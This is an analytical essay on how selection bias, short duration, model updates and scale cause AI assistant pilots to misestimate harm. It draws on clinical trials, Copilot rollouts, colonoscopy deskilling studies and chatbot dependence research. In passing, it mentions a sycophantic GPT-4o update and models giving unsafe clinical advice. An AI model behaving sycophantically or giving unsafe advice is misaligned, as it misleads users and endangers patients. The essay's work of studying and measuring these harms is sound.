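According to the trial's abstract, the assistance "was safe". Alastair Denniston, one of the paper's authors, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that the trial shows AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows". But according to the paper's discussion section, the lack of a difference between the groups should not be taken as evidence of "safety equivalence", because the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and had no prespecified test for them.

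The trial provides reasonable evidence that the tool did not cause a large rise in treatment failure. The adjusted analysis gives an upper limit of one additional failure per 1,000 patients, but the raw counts, ignoring clustering, would allow up to about seven. The trial was designed to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, and a trial of its size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5%.

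Reviewers also examined 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, and attributed none of them to the tool. For 4,693 patients, the rule of three then gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,560 on the rate of serious harm from the tool, if the reviewers could recognise every case. If they could recognise only one in five, the limit is about 1 in 310. The real share may be even lower, because a patient hospitalised with pneumonia because of bad advice looks much like any other patient with pneumonia.

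The trial doesn't show that the tool leaves the risk of death or hospitalisation unchanged. In the main comparison, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group died or went to hospital. The interval for the odds runs from 70% lower to 94% higher with the tool, so it might prevent most of these events or nearly double them. Near the upper end, the tool would cause about three extra deaths or hospitalisations per 1,000 patients.

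Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The formula above gives a consistent result, with about 77,000 patients needed in each group to detect a rate 25% higher than the comparison group's. Penda records some 400,000 visits a year, so it has enough patients, but telephoning each of them twice and having physicians judge every event would be a huge undertaking. The trial's stakeholders decided not to extend it.

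The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that accompanied red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers could reject such advice, but the panel thought their decision to follow or ignore the tool was unjustified in 72% of cases. GPT-4o is now far behind current models. A newer model may well give unsafe advice less often, which would make the tool safer but the remaining harm even harder to measure.

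### Physicians who saw the same patients

A reviewer who reads only a health worker's note can judge whether the treatment fits the recorded symptoms, but not whether the health worker missed a symptom or failed to record it. Abaluck and colleagues designed their Nigerian study to detect such omissions. Each health worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, received the model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician also rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which was the revised one. The researchers offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

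The health workers said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. But the physicians found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and the model's feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The feedback slightly reduced the number of missing medicines, but it raised the number of tests the physicians considered useless from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

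Three academic physicians also reviewed the written notes for 59 of these patients. They judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same 59 patients found a fall of less than 4 points, which could again be due to chance. The 59 were not a random sample. The academics may also have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, where the benefit of treatment comes years later. But the 13% and 16% reductions in Kenya also came from physicians reading notes, and on-site physicians might have found less improvement there too.

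The health workers were hardly better than chance at filtering the model's advice. Of all its recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers followed.

Laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. The feedback led health workers to add 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infection, two of which came back positive. It also led them to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. Dropping those tests was a saving, but the model was not finding the patients whom the health workers had missed.

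The tests also revealed cases the physicians had missed. About 11% of the patients in the anaemia comparison had an abnormal result, and the physicians had failed to order a test for roughly nine in ten of them. If the researchers had judged the health workers only by their agreement with the physicians, most of the missed anaemia would have counted as good care.

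## Who takes part: volunteers and enthusiastic sites

Even if an organisation recognises every harm in its pilot, it counts only the harms among the people who took part. If later users differ from the participants in ways that affect how often the assistant causes harm, the pilot's harm rate will be wrong for the rollout. This is selection bias, and it can enter a pilot in four ways.

Offices that offer to host the pilot often have a manager who likes the idea and staff with a little time to spare. Within an office, some people then volunteer, as about 70% of licence holders did at the Department for Business and Trade.

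Participants also choose which tasks to give the assistant. An official may ask it for a covering letter but work out a difficult entitlement by hand. Sometimes the organisers choose for everyone, as the Department for Work and Pensions did when it kept Copilot out of its Jobcentres.

Finally, only some results reach the people who decide on the rollout. Lapsed Copilot users mostly say they stopped because they distrusted its answers, according to The Next Web's *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*. Someone who gave up in week three may not answer a survey in week twelve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users got a seriously wrong answer. If 10% of them and 40% of the others complete the final survey, those 100 users will account for only 2.7% of the replies, though they were 10% of all users.

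These selections can compound. If each of the four halved the apparent harm rate, managers would see a sixteenth of the real one.

### A larger pilot with the same kind of people

Suppose the assistant harms 0.1% of careful users, who check its answers against the rules, and 1% of everybody else. Careful people like to try new tools, so they make up 90% of the pilot but only 30% of the rollout. The two harm rates are then

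pilot: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

rollout: 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 1% = 0.73%

From the pilot's rate, managers would expect the assistant to harm 950 of 500,000 people, but it will harm 3,650. The next table shows what they would conclude from pilots of different sizes, if each pilot produced about the expected number of harms and the managers assumed later users would be like the participants.

| Pilot users | Harms in the pilot | 95% interval for the number harmed in the rollout |
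|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 120 to 3,600 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 570 to 1,480 |
| 100,000 | 190 | 820 to 1,100 |

The smallest pilot's interval comes closest to including the true figure, because it is so wide. With 100,000 users the interval is narrow, and the true figure is more than three times its upper end. Enlarging the pilot has made the managers more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

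About 15% of pilots with 1,000 such users would record no harm. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.3%, or 1,500 people in the rollout, which is less than half the true number. That bound would be correct for 500,000 people like the participants. The bound for the actual rollout depends mostly on the less careful users, and the pilot included only 100 of them. With no harm among those 100, their rate could still be as high as 3%. They make up 70% of the rollout, so the upper bound for the whole rollout is about 2.1%, or more than 10,000 people. A pilot of about 140 people chosen at random from the future users would have given the same bound.

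An organisation could adjust for the difference in this way if it knew who was careful. But it usually knows people's grade, age and job, so it can only adjust for those and hope they capture what matters.

### Opower's first ten sites

The best measurement of how well such adjustments work comes from outside AI. The American company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send households letters that compared their electricity use with their neighbours' and suggested ways to save. Nearly every supplier ran its programme as a randomised trial in which some households received no letters. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected the results of 111 of these trials, covering 8.6 million households and 58 suppliers.

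The first ten trials included 508,000 households, and the letters cut their electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on those households to predict the savings at the next 101 sites, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. One standard method predicted savings of about 1.9% and another about 1.7%. The later sites saved an average of 1.26%, so the first prediction was about a half too high and the second about a third too high. In a national programme, the error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

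Adjusting for household differences did not correct the bias. Homes with electric heating saved more, and the later sites had more such homes, so the first method raised the prediction when it should have lowered it. Allcott found no correlation across sites between predicted and actual savings.

Volunteering by households can't explain this, because the suppliers sent the letters without asking and only about 0.6% of recipients opted out in the first year. The selection came from which suppliers joined and which customers they wrote to first. Opower's founders approached 50 to 100 suppliers to sign up the first ten. Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to agree, and their customers responded more to the letters. Many suppliers also started with customers who used a lot of electricity and so had more to cut. For-profit suppliers, whose customers saved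 less, tended to wait until others had reported good results or the government had tightened its conservation rules.

Allcott found little sign that Opower or the suppliers had deliberately picked the areas where the letters would work best. At the time, nobody knew which areas those were. The suppliers' recorded characteristics explained just under a third of the decline in the letters' effect between earlier and later sites.

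Adding more sites reduced the error only slowly. The 46 sites that started after January 2012 saved only 1.05% on average. Allcott compared the average for the first sites to join with the average for the same number of sites chosen at random, and the random sample gave the better prediction until nearly all 111 sites had joined. Before Opower took up the idea, researchers had tested it by hanging comparisons with the neighbours on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb. The effect there was three to six times as large as in Opower's first ten programmes.

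A comparison group doesn't solve this problem. Each of Opower's trials gave a sound estimate of the letters' effect on its own households, and the mistake was to apply that estimate elsewhere. An AI assistant's effects could easily vary more from site to site than those of the letters, which were much the same everywhere, because each organisation connects the assistant to different files, uses different security settings and trains its staff differently.

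### Surgeons and sepsis alarms

Site selection can lead trials to understate a risk as well as overstate a benefit, as Opower's early sites did. Allcott gives the example of two large trials in the 1990s of carotid endarterectomy, an operation on a narrowed artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials had good results, and the number of operations nearly doubled. A later study of a broader set of hospital records found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at some of those hospitals.

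Something similar happened with an AI model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records, developed the model on data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Such models are usually scored by the chance that they rank a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. In its own documents, Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

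In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital from 2018 and 2019. The model scored 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic also objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. In 2022 Epic revised the model and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The model was much simpler than today's language models, so its score is little guide to how they would perform. But by giving this advice, Epic in effect admitted that good results at the first sites were not enough to rely on at the next one.

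### Two trials of Copilot

The National Health Service in England and Britain's tax office, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), have tried Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported very different savings.

In a trial, the NHS gave Copilot to more than 30,000 staff in 90 organisations. In October 2025 the government announced that Copilot could save 43 minutes per person per day, a figure that Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* describes as self-reported. In June 2026 the NHS announced that 505,000 staff would get Copilot, under a contract that The Next Web values at about £120 million. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* cites the 43 minutes as a finding of the trial and argues that Copilot will let staff spend more time on patients.

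The government had not published the method behind the 43-minute figure. The magazine *Private Eye* later reported on a document released under freedom of information law. As Office Watch retells it, the participating organisations had reportedly nominated the 86 case studies behind the figure, although elsewhere the document puts the number of case studies at 69. It also contains estimates of 33 minutes a day and of four hours a month, which is about 12 minutes per working day. Accenture, the consultancy that wrote the evaluation, also sells help installing Copilot.

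Nominations can produce a large figure even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose the 30,000 participants saved an average of 12 minutes, and their savings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11 minutes, so that some people lost time. If each of the 90 organisations nominated the person who had saved the most among its 330 or so participants, those 90 people would have saved about 44 minutes on average. Nobody knows whether the health service's figures arose this way, but a manager can't learn from 86 success stories what the other 29,914 people experienced.

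HMRC allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random across its job roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. It then adjusted for two other kinds of selection, because some people had used Copilot much more than others and the survey respondents were not typical of licence holders. After these adjustments, the time saved was 2% to 3% of participants' working week, or about 60 minutes for someone working full time.

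The difference between 43 and 12 minutes doesn't cleanly measure selection bias, because hospital staff and tax officials do different work and both figures rest on people's own estimates of the time they saved. Still, HMRC's figure estimates the average saving for everyone who received a licence, which is what someone planning a rollout needs. Across 505,000 people in the health service working 20 days a month, saving 43 minutes a day would total 7.2 million hours a month, while saving 12 minutes would total 2 million.

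HMRC went ahead too, starting with 32,000 licences and planning for 50,000 in 2026, as Horton (2025) reports in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*. It cited a projection from a pilot that Copilot would save two million hours a year. If that projection covered all 50,000 licences, the saving would be 40 hours a year per licence, or a little under an hour a week.

### The same selection applied to harms

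Both figures measure a benefit. If the health service had counted harms the way it reportedly counted minutes, it would have found almost none, because a hospital asked for its best examples of Copilot at work would not send in a failure, such as a discharge letter with the wrong dose.

The size of the trial would then make the result look much stronger than it was. By the rule of three, no harm among 30,000 independent users gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the rate of harm, or about 50 people in a rollout to 505,000. No harm among 86 users gives an upper bound of 3.5%, or about 17,600 people. Even the second bound would be too low, because it assumes a random sample, and the organisations chose the 86 users for their success.

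Some of these harms would also fall on patients. NHS England expects medical secretaries to use Copilot for letters to patients, and ward clerks to use it for discharges. It is giving every hospital trust licences in proportion to its staff numbers, typically starting at around 2,000. So trusts that would never have offered to join a pilot will also get Copilot, including those with the fewest people free to check its drafts.

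HMRC's random allocation of licences would have been a much better basis for counting harms, since it removed the effect of volunteering. But people who received a licence could still choose how much to use it and for what. HMRC's adjustment for survey response also might not work for harms. Someone who saved no time may ignore a survey out of boredom, whereas someone who sent a taxpayer the wrong bill may be eager to complain or may prefer that nobody found out. An evaluator would have to follow up some of the people who didn't reply to learn which.

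The rollout may also leave out the least interested staff, because HMRC requires people to complete a 90-minute course before it switches on their licence. If only willing, trained staff use the assistant after the rollout, a pilot with willing, trained staff is a fair guide to its harms. The pilot is no longer a fair guide if managers later drop the course or start to expect everybody to use the tool.

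### Enthusiasts can also run into more trouble

Volunteers do not always make a system look safer than it is. Enthusiasts use an assistant more often and try odder things with it, so they may run into failures that a reluctant colleague would never meet, as Anthropic's employees did with their office shop. If so, a system that gets through a pilot among enthusiasts without incident has passed a harder test than one that does so among typical staff.

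Whether that is right depends partly on whether risk is measured per use or per person. Suppose enthusiasts use the assistant ten times a working day, or 650 times in three months, and one use in 100,000 leads to harm. Other staff use it only twice a day, or 130 times in three months, but they check its output less, so one use in 25,000 leads to harm. Over three months, the assistant harms 0.65% of the enthusiasts and 0.52% of the others. A pilot with only enthusiasts would therefore slightly overstate the share of people harmed at the start of the rollout, even though each use is four times as dangerous for the others. If the others later use the assistant ten times a day as well, it will harm 2.6% of them every three months, four times the pilot's rate.

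Selection bias hides harm when the traits that lead people to join, such as skill, spare time and a habit of checking, also protect them. It exaggerates harm when joining mainly goes with heavier use or harder tasks. Organisers who choose enthusiastic staff but restrict them to simple letters lose the benefit of their curiosity, and the pilot still hides harm because these staff are unusually good at catching mistakes.

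A clean record among enthusiasts is also harder to interpret than a failure. If none of them acts on a repealed regulation, this may only be because they know the regulations, so it is weak evidence about new recruits who don't.

Site selection can bias estimates of different harms in different directions, even at the same sites. Allcott compared American hospitals that had hosted clinical trials with those that never had. The trial hospitals followed better surgical procedures and had lower death rates from heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. They also had more complications and more conditions acquired in hospital, possibly because their patients were sicker to begin with. A pilot at those hospitals might therefore understate one risk of a new tool and overstate another.

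Some staff who are reluctant to use an AI assistant may be more careful with confidential files than colleagues who adopt it early. Among the people at HMRC who did not use Copilot, 46% cited concerns about security and data privacy. If managers later require such staff to use the assistant, leaks per user could be lower than in the pilot.

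## What a short pilot misses

An organisation with a budget for 1,000 user-months of observation could give the assistant to 1,000 people for one month or to 100 people for ten. If it records no harm in either pilot, the rule of three gives both the same upper bound, 0.3% per user-month. But the two pilots provide the same evidence only if people are as likely to be harmed in their first month with the assistant as in their tenth.

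### Two hazard curves

The hazard is the harm rate at a given point in a person's use, such as the seventh month. If h₁ is the hazard in the first month, h₂ in the second and so on, a pilot of n people that lasts T months should produce

expected harms = n × (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T)

Suppose one harm affects 0.5% of users in every month of use. Another never occurs in the first six months, and then affects 1% of users a month. Over a full year, the two harms occur equally often.

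| Pilot | Expected harms if the hazard is constant | Expected harms if it starts after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 1 month | 5 | 0 |
| 100 people for 10 months | 5 | 4 |
| 1,000 people for 3 months | 15 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 people for 3 months | 15,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 people for 12 months | 60 | 60 |

A three-month pilot can't detect the delayed harm, however many people take part, because each participant's risk of it is zero during those months. The earlier upper bound of 6,000 people harmed in a year-long rollout to 500,000 assumed the same risk every month, but the delayed harm would affect 30,000 people in that year.

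The hazard rate can also fall over time. If 2% of users make a harmful beginner's mistake in their first month and 0.1% do in each later month, a pilot of 1,000 people for one month would be expected to produce 20 harms, while a pilot of 100 people for ten months would produce about three, although both total 1,000 person-months. A manager who projected the first month's 2% rate over a year would overestimate the harm almost eightfold.

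### Novelty wears off

A short pilot mostly observes beginners, as the Australian Treasury's Copilot trial did, and their early enthusiasm is a poor guide to later use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an experiment by Croes and Antheunis in which people had seven five-minute conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They liked it less over time and told it less about themselves, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. Anyone planning from that result would expect attachment to fade.

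Results were different among people who chose a companion chatbot and kept using it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, twice, about 12 months apart. Of the 439 who answered both times, 108 had stopped using it. Among the other 331, the number who described some form of companionship with the chatbot rose from 173 to 217. Average attachment can therefore fall while a minority becomes more attached, and a pilot that reports only the average will miss that minority.

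### Checking declines as trust builds

Early caution also fades. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports on a year spent with 42 staff of a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI tool for planning radiation treatment. One administrator called the numbers from the early months "gold," with planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better.

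One planner, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the tool's suggestion. No errors followed, so the change did not show up in the hospital's figures. A senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." Around the sixth month the worries became more concrete, and by the ninth at least three of the seven planners in the study said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the tool, they took longer than they once had.

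This is weak evidence of lost skill, because it relies mainly on self-reports and the study had no comparison group. Staff also remained more vigilant with unusual cases. But a three-month pilot at that hospital would have shown little beyond the 15%.

As staff become less vigilant, a system can even appear to improve. Suppose an AI office assistant makes 100 serious errors every month. In the first month, staff catch and report 90 of them, and the other 10 do damage. By the ninth month, staff catch only 50, so reports have fallen by almost half even though the number of errors that do damage has risen from 10 to 50.

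People may also change how they supervise a system instead of supervising it less. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask for approval before each action or proceed without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users give it more freedom. But The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's analysis, shows that experienced users also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to users no longer approving each step in advance and instead intervening when they want to correct something. This may be sensible, but an interruption helps only if the user notices the problem in time. A pilot full of beginners would have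 tested approval in advance, not this way of supervising.

Evidence on whether trust makes people check ordinary chatbots' answers less is indirect. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that earlier research had not directly tested this in everyday use. It also notes that chatbot users can quickly look a fact up elsewhere, which is often impossible in the settings where researchers have studied reliance. An official with the regulations open in another window can check an answer more easily than a radiation planner can, but this helps only if the official still checks.

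### Loss of skill: the colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional skill comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software that marks suspicious spots on the screen raised this rate by about 8 percentage points across 20 randomised trials.

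*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

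After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations that used it. A manager who compared only examinations from this period would have seen a rate about three points higher with AI, although both rates were below the 28.4% found before its introduction. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance. Still, when a pilot compares the same people's work with and without a system, the system may already have affected their work without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain part of the benefit in the earlier randomised trials.

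The study has serious weaknesses. It was observational, and as *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, season, time trends or a different mix of patients could explain the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The rate fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would be expected if their autumn rates had been high by chance. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

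Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a quicker measure that needs no laboratory. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal, which was no different from the rate before AI after adjustment.

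Pedersen's team measured performance after doctors had stopped using the AI, whereas the Polish team measured it while doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen's team therefore suggests that the effect may be temporary. Their result is also compatible with a real loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss among inexperienced doctors.

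A Japanese study is a closer test of the Polish result, because its doctors also alternated between rooms with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one centre. Detection rates without AI did not fall, and the doctors who had started with high rates kept improving. This study was not randomised either, and the doctors' growing experience could again have hidden some loss of skill.

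The colonoscopy studies make loss of skill a plausible but unconfirmed risk. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm it. If the Polish result is right, the drop appeared within about three months. A pilot of that length could have detected it, but only if it tested people without the assistant. Most pilots record only the work done with it.

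### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports one of the largest experiments on emotional dependence, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three forms of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

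On average, participants became less lonely and spent less time with other people. Both changes were tiny, and without a group that didn't use a chatbot, the researchers could not separate them from the effects of holidays or the season. For the same amount of use, people who used either voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, but this advantage shrank with longer daily use.

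People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end of the month, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so the study can't show that longer use caused these differences. Someone having a bad month may have turned to the chatbot more.

Four weeks are enough to compare voice with text among new participants, but they are a weak test of whether dependence develops. The average participant talked for 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total, which a heavy user of a companion chatbot might exceed in two days. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so any dependence that formed in the first few days counted as part of the baseline. They acknowledge that 28 days may not capture longer-term effects.

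A longer follow-up can help show whether problems appear after a short pilot ends. In a smaller experiment in 2024, Chandra and colleagues had 89 people use a chatbot for social and emotional conversations for five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Attachment grew in the first group, but dependence did not measurably rise in either. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 of the 149 participants a year later and found no clear difference between the original groups. Only seven people scored above the midpoint on a scale of problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives.

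That is mildly reassuring, but the follow-up was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the groups. It was also the first survey to measure problematic use, so it can't show whether such use had risen. The follow-up may also have missed the people most at risk. The 35 people who did not take part were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of participants.

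It did find a possible early warning. Participants who reported in 2024 any use of AI to escape problems or for company scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale a year later. The short experiment could not have revealed this, but the finding depended on a question included in it.

Among the Character.AI users, sustained use over the year was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact and well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw. Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey.

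### When the vendor changes the model

The system, as well as the people using it, can change during those months. Fang and colleagues published their results in March 2025 and noted that these were specific to ChatGPT and its safety measures at the time. A month later, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o under the same name, and the evidence about dependence on GPT-4o no longer clearly applied. That evidence became relevant again when OpenAI restored the previous version, then stopped being relevant for users who moved to newer models.

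How much of a pilot's record survives an update depends on how likely it is that the update left the relevant behaviour alone. In the earlier example, a clean pilot of 1,000 users lowered the chance that the assistant leaks claimants' details from 20% to about 8%. Now suppose there is a 70% chance that an update doesn't touch this fault, and that otherwise the new version is as likely to have it as an assistant nobody has tested. The probability is then

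0.7 × 8.4% + 0.3 × 20% = 11.9%

After four such updates it is about 17%, so most of what the manager learned about this fault has gone.

The pilot can't supply the 70%. Someone could support it by asking the new version the pilot's stored questions and comparing the answers, which takes little work and should also reveal whether old failures have returned. But stored questions don't show how people will react to a model that writes more persuasively, or what they will ask once it can do more. Vendors mostly update models to improve them, so a manager might reasonably expect fewer errors overall, but that doesn't mean any particular fault will become rarer. When Anthropic updated the model in its shop, old failures became rarer and new ones appeared.

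A pilot's evidence about the workplace stays relevant longer than its evidence about the model. Updating the model doesn't fix a clinic's poor lighting or slow internet, and staff who had no time to check the old model's answers probably won't have time to check the new one's.

### The cost of waiting

A year-long pilot would reveal more slow harms, but it would also delay the benefits of wider deployment. If the assistant saves 500,000 people £50 million worth of time every three months, extending the pilot from three months to twelve forgoes £150 million worth. In medicine, the delay could lead to deaths. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference presentation by Butt and colleagues, who found that 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. If the software caused the whole difference, withholding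 it from 500,000 patients would mean about 500 more cancers. That assumption is far from certain, because the study was observational, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

A long pilot may also produce detailed evidence about a model that the vendor has since withdrawn. Freezing the model for a year would keep the evidence consistent, but it would leave users with an outdated and possibly less safe product.

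Both objections are good reasons not to delay the full rollout for a year, but neither justifies ending the monitoring of pilot participants after three months. Suppose the organisation rolls the assistant out to 500,000 people as soon as the pilot ends, and the delayed harm from the table is real. The 1,000 participants enter their seventh month when the new users enter their fourth. Over the next three months, the participants would be expected to suffer about 30 harms. Even if someone recognises and reports only one in five, the organisation would have about six reports before the 500,000 new users reach their own seventh month and start to suffer about 5,000 harms a month.

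Following participants also reduces the problem of obsolete evidence, because they receive each update as it is released. The follow-up then shows how a year of using a changing product affects people, and users in the rollout will have a changing product too. It can't easily show which version caused an effect, but this may not matter much for harms that come from habit, such as loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues studied only one product, but they argue that their result applies to other products because people generally tend to rely too heavily on such tools.

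The organisation has to prepare for this before the pilot ends. It needs participants' agreement to be contacted later, a measure of their unassisted skill from before they started, and a plan for tracing those who leave or stop using the assistant. Suh and colleagues kept three quarters of their participants by paying them $20 for a survey that typically took 19 minutes, so cost need not be the obstacle. Keeping a comparison group is harder, because none is left once everybody has the assistant.

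The warning time can't be longer than the participants' head start. If a harm takes two years to appear and participants started three months early, the other users will have had the assistant for 21 months when the harm appears in the pilot. Three months' notice may be enough to bring back regular practice without the assistant, but it may be too little for people who have come to depend on a chatbot emotionally, since taking it away could itself distress them.

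## What changes when use grows

A rollout to 500,000 people brings about 500 times as much use as a pilot of 1,000. If the risk per use stays the same, growth only makes existing harms more numerous and easier to see, and the arithmetic for rare harms applies. But growth can also raise the risk per use, in which case even a sound pilot's harm rate will underestimate the rollout's.

### Rare cases in a large population

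OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these shares to ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

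| Users | With possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week | With signs of suicidal planning in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 500,000 | 350 | 750 |
| 800 million | 560,000 | 1.2 million |

If a pilot had 1,000 users who resembled ChatGPT's, there would be an even chance that none showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Over three months the pilot would probably include a few people in crisis, but we can't tell how many from the weekly figures, because the same people may appear in more than one week. Officials are also less likely to mention suicidal thoughts to an office assistant than to a chatbot at home.

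These figures measure distress among users, not harm caused by the model. Many of these people would have been in crisis even without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. Estimating harm would require knowing how often the model responded badly and what difference that made. If the model responded dangerously to 1% of the people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people a week worldwide, but a pilot of 1,000 users would produce one such response about every 67 weeks.

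A model's error rate in ordinary use is hard to measure. OpenAI tested its updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91% of the responses met its standards. But the company had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% is not the error rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who rated the model's responses also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

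Even counting the people in distress is difficult, because false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and an automated search finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 630 people and wrongly flag about 1,000. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

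Suppose the rules on housing support change, and each of 500,000 officials has a 1% chance of misreading them. About 5,000 officials will get the rules wrong. If all the officials instead rely on one assistant with the same 1% chance of misreading the rules, the expected number is still 5,000, but there is a 99% chance that no official gets them wrong and a 1% chance that all 500,000 do. An organisation may be able to trace and correct the decisions of 5,000 officials before families start to lose their homes, but probably not those of 500,000.

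Wider use can also remove an independent check on the assistant's mistakes. During the pilot, an official who drafts a letter with the assistant may ask a colleague who doesn't have it to check the letter. If each of them misses 5% of serious errors, independently of the other, 1 error in 400 gets through. After the rollout, the colleague may check the letter by asking the same assistant, which gives the same wrong answer. In the worst case, the colleague then misses every error that the official missed, and 1 in 20 gets through. That is 20 times as many as in the pilot, although neither the assistant nor the officials have become worse.

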